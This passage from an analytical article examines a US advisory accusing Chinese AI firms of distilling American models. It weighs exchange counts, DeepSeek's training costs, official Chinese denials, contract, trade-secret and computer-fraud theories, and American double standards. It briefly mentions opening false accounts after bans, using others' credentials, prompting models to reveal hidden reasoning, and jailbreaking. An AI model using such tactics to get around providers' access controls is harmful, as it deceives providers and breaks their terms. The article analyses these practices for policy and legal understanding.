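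Chinese researchers sometimes say openly that they trained a model on an American model's output. Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write non-Chinese training examples for small versions of Qwen. In February 2026, a team from the food-delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that it had trained a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents. These papers show that the practice is common, but they concern particular skills in small models, not the companies' best models.

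Wildeford and Bearman want the US government to sanction the companies, but they call the amount of capability transferred "unclear and disputed". They point out that Chinese companies can train strong models independently and make genuine advances. They worry that distillation makes China look more self-sufficient than it is, and compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

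The agencies apply the word "core" to all six companies, but the public evidence is much stronger for some than for others. It is strongest for MiniMax, which had 13 million exchanges with Claude while preparing a model and redirected nearly half its traffic within a day. It is weak for StepFun and Z.AI, where nobody has published an exchange count, and for DeepSeek, whose known use of Claude was small. It would be easier to defend the claim that distillation is an important shortcut for some of these companies.

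### DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges

Sokhansanj argues from DeepSeek's low count that its distillation may have been close to what every AI company does, although its models are among China's most powerful. The count can be judged against the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which was about 800,000 examples according to its paper on the model. Roughly 600,000 of these contain worked reasoning, and DeepSeek says an earlier stage of R1 produced them. The other 200,000 or so cover writing, factual questions and other tasks, and DeepSeek says they came from V3 or V3's own training data.

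If each of the 150,000 exchanges with Claude had become one example, they would make up about 19% of that set. This gives a useful sense of scale, but Anthropic doesn't date the exchanges, and they may all have taken place after DeepSeek released R1.

Even with the right dates, the exchanges' influence can't be determined from their number. A distiller might throw away nine answers in ten, which would reduce 150,000 exchanges to 15,000 examples. But the influence could also be much larger than the count suggests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers. If DeepSeek collected 50,000 grades and trained a small grading model on them, that model could then score ten million of DeepSeek's own answers during RL. Claude's judgement would have influenced all ten million scores, although the RL training data would contain none of its text.

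A small number of examples can also matter because of when a developer uses them. Before R1's main RL stage, DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of long chains of thought so that it would start with a readable way of reasoning. DeepSeek writes that it got some of these by prompting models for detailed answers, but it doesn't name the models. If there were 5,000 such examples, they would be only 0.6% of 800,000, but the rest of the model's training built on them.

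A distillation project can use relatively few answers, as researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed in November 2024. Reuters reports that they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

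Anthropic's count of 150,000 also covers only Claude. If DeepSeek relied mainly on GPT, as the release dates suggest for the first V3 and R1, the count provides very little information about its main teacher model.

### The $5.6 million

The agencies call DeepSeek's "publicly quoted training costs of $5.6M" misleading because the figure leaves out the true cost of data from malicious distillation. DeepSeek calculated the figure in its V3 report by multiplying the hours its graphics processors (GPUs) ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

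| Stage of training V3 | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on general text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, including fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek states that its $5.6 million figure for V3 covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the machines. The 2,788,000 GPU hours it counts would take 57 days on the 2,048 GPUs DeepSeek used. Buying those GPUs at an illustrative $30,000 each would have cost $61 million. Many news reports misleadingly treated the $5.6 million as the whole price of a frontier model.

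The only item the agencies add to this list of exclusions is the distilled data. They don't estimate its cost, and the price of the API calls would add little to the total. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were worth $3,750 to $7,500, or about 0.1% of the $5.6 million. Even 8 billion tokens at $60 per million, OpenAI's price for o1's output, would have cost $480,000, or less than 9% of it.

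The agencies may be using "true cost" to mean what American companies spent to develop the abilities that DeepSeek allegedly copied. That sum could be enormous, but companies don't normally include such spending in their training costs. DeepSeek also left out what Google spent on inventing the transformer, the design on which V3 and nearly all other language models are based, but Google published the transformer for anyone to use. The objection is therefore about permission, and recalculating DeepSeek's costs would not resolve it.

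SecureWorld similarly points out that the agencies use DeepSeek's own report against it without any independent accounting. The agencies don't dispute the number of GPU-hours, either. Caixin Global overstates their position when it says they called DeepSeek's claim about its computing power use false.

The dispute also concerns V3, although the agencies raise it in a paragraph that names only R1. When DeepSeek published its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it reported that the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000. Distilled reasoning would have been far more useful in that training than in V3's training on 14.8 trillion tokens of general text.

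### The replies

In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), published on 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusations and defended distillation as a neutral technique. It also accused Washington of protecting a monopoly and promised countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, attributed Chinese AI to technological self-reliance. Liu Chang, a spokesperson at the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's progress, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.

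None of these officials discussed the false accounts, the shared subscriptions or the model lists. The Commerce Ministry came closest when it called the "broad geographic restrictions" in American user agreements unfair. A company that had never evaded the restrictions would have little reason to care about them, though the ministry may have been speaking for Chinese customers in general.

In July, after the accusation about Fable 5 and K3, the ministry had argued more specifically that American officials ignored the extremely short interval between the releases of Chinese and American models, according to CSET's translation. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, making the same argument with dates. Xia said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days.

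The joke works only if Fable 5 was new on 1 July, but that was roughly when Anthropic restored access to it after the June export controls. Xia's reply is a good argument against the idea that K3 is little more than a copy of Fable 5. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, and Kratsios's accusation doesn't require Moonshot to have trained all of K3 on Fable's output.

None of the six companies responded when reporters asked about the advisory, and as of 10 September The Next Web knew of no rebuttal from any of them on the details. Alibaba also did not respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's accusation in June and about its researchers' papers in November. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because lawyers often advise it and the government was already answering on the companies' behalf.

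DeepSeek gave its fullest known answer a year before the advisory, during *Nature*'s review of the R1 paper. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying V3 model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said afterwards that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't copied OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' results suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without them.

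This denial is substantive, and the agencies would need more evidence than they have published to refute it. But it covers only R1 and OpenAI, not the later versions of V3 or the alleged use of Claude, Gemini and Grok.

### Contract, trade secrets and computer fraud

The agencies write that the companies violated American companies' terms of use, which is a claim about contracts. The Commerce Department went further in Chengdu, warning that some of the conduct could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials replied that they were open to acting if it did, according to a US official, but made no concrete commitments. Whether the conduct amounts to theft depends on which conduct is in question.

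| Conduct | Breach of contract | Theft of trade secrets | Computer fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a rival model on answers from an honestly registered account | Yes, if the terms forbid it | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Opening false accounts, especially after a ban | Yes | Possible but weak | Plausible |
| Logging in with other people's credentials | Yes, if the user accepted the terms | Possible but weak | Strongest case |
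| Extracting hidden reasoning | Yes | Plausible but untested | Unclear |
| Buying a reseller's logs | Doubtful for the buyer | Unlikely for ordinary answers | Unlikely for the buyer |
| Training on GPT-oss-20b | No, the licence permits it | No | No |

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids using its outputs this way without permission. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a laboratory that buys access from a reseller, or "transfer station", may never have seen the Anthropic terms that the reseller accepted. Anthropic would also have to prove what it lost and then collect the money from a company in China. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law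 clearly defines distillation.

Copyright offers little protection against distillation. Sokhansanj explains that distillation doesn't copy a model's code, and that American law protects AI-generated text only if a person contributed enough of the authorship.

A trade secret must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. An answer that any subscriber can get probably doesn't qualify. The closest precedent Sokhansanj finds is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes that anyone could request online. The defendants had allegedly gathered enough of a private database to threaten its owner's business. A distiller doesn't reconstruct a database, so the case offers at most weak support for a similar claim against one. Sokhansanj also mentions a more recent lawsuit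 that treated jailbreaking as theft of trade secrets, but the parties settled before the court ruled.

Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade-secret protection, now that OpenAI has disclosed a campaign to extract it. American trade-secret law permits reverse engineering but forbids acquiring secrets by misrepresentation, so a court would have to decide which of these is closer to tricking a model into revealing its reasoning. DeepSeek's alleged prompts would be a weak test case because they asked only for a reconstruction of the reasoning, not for the hidden reasoning itself.

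The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main law against computer fraud, prohibits entering a computer system without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to view information don't break this law merely by viewing it for a forbidden purpose. That rule would probably protect a paying customer who secretly trains a rival model. A distiller who returns under a false name after a ban seems to have a weaker defense. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get protected records from a public state website. Those records were private, whereas Claude's answers are for sale, but Sokhansanj still considers this the most promising legal route. It would punish the use of false accounts, not distillation itself.

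The US government can also act without winning in court. Wildeford and Bearman recommend putting the companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to them. A listing requires only reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. They also propose sanctions under a 2022 law against trade-secret theft, but admit that applying it to distillation would be a new interpretation of the law. The obstacle to listing the companies is mostly diplomatic. Uren cites a Reuters report from June that the US had planned to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid raising tensions with China.

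### The charge of double standards

China's Commerce Ministry says American companies' research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It doesn't name the companies, but American firms do build on Chinese work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers making products from Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) gives the example of Cursor, an AI coding company that based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. This is a weak parallel with the advisory's allegations, because Moonshot published Kimi's weights for others to use and Cursor didn't need a false account to get them.

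Distillation between American companies is a better parallel. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distill one another. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the victims. Musk's testimony makes it harder to treat unauthorized distillation as a specifically Chinese offence, though it doesn't show that xAI used fraudulent accounts or took anything like 13 million exchanges.

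Some large American companies have also objected to a broad crackdown. In a letter published on 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face in asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorized data collection. According to Caixin Global, Meta released a model in August and openly described its use of distillation. These companies have their own interests, since cheap open models help sell Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud services. Their letter is compatible with much of the advisory, because they asked for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction.

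The other half of the charge is that American laboratories trained their models on other people's work without permission. Thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading their books in bulk from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and other developers still face lawsuits from writers, artists and news organizations.

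The Next Web says the American answer distinguishes getting around access controls from collecting text from the open web, and considers this distinction real but narrower than the agencies' framing suggests. The distinction doesn't help Anthropic much with the books, which came from pirate libraries rather than the open web. The judge in the lawsuit over the books ruled in June 2025 that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic's legal trouble came from how it got the books, and the strongest case against the Chinese companies similarly concerns how they got access to Claude.

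This weakens the moral case for giving American laboratories new property rights in their models' answers. Sokhansanj argues that such rights would let the laboratories learn from everyone else's work while stopping others from learning from theirs. None of this helps establish whether MiniMax or Moonshot did what the agencies allege.
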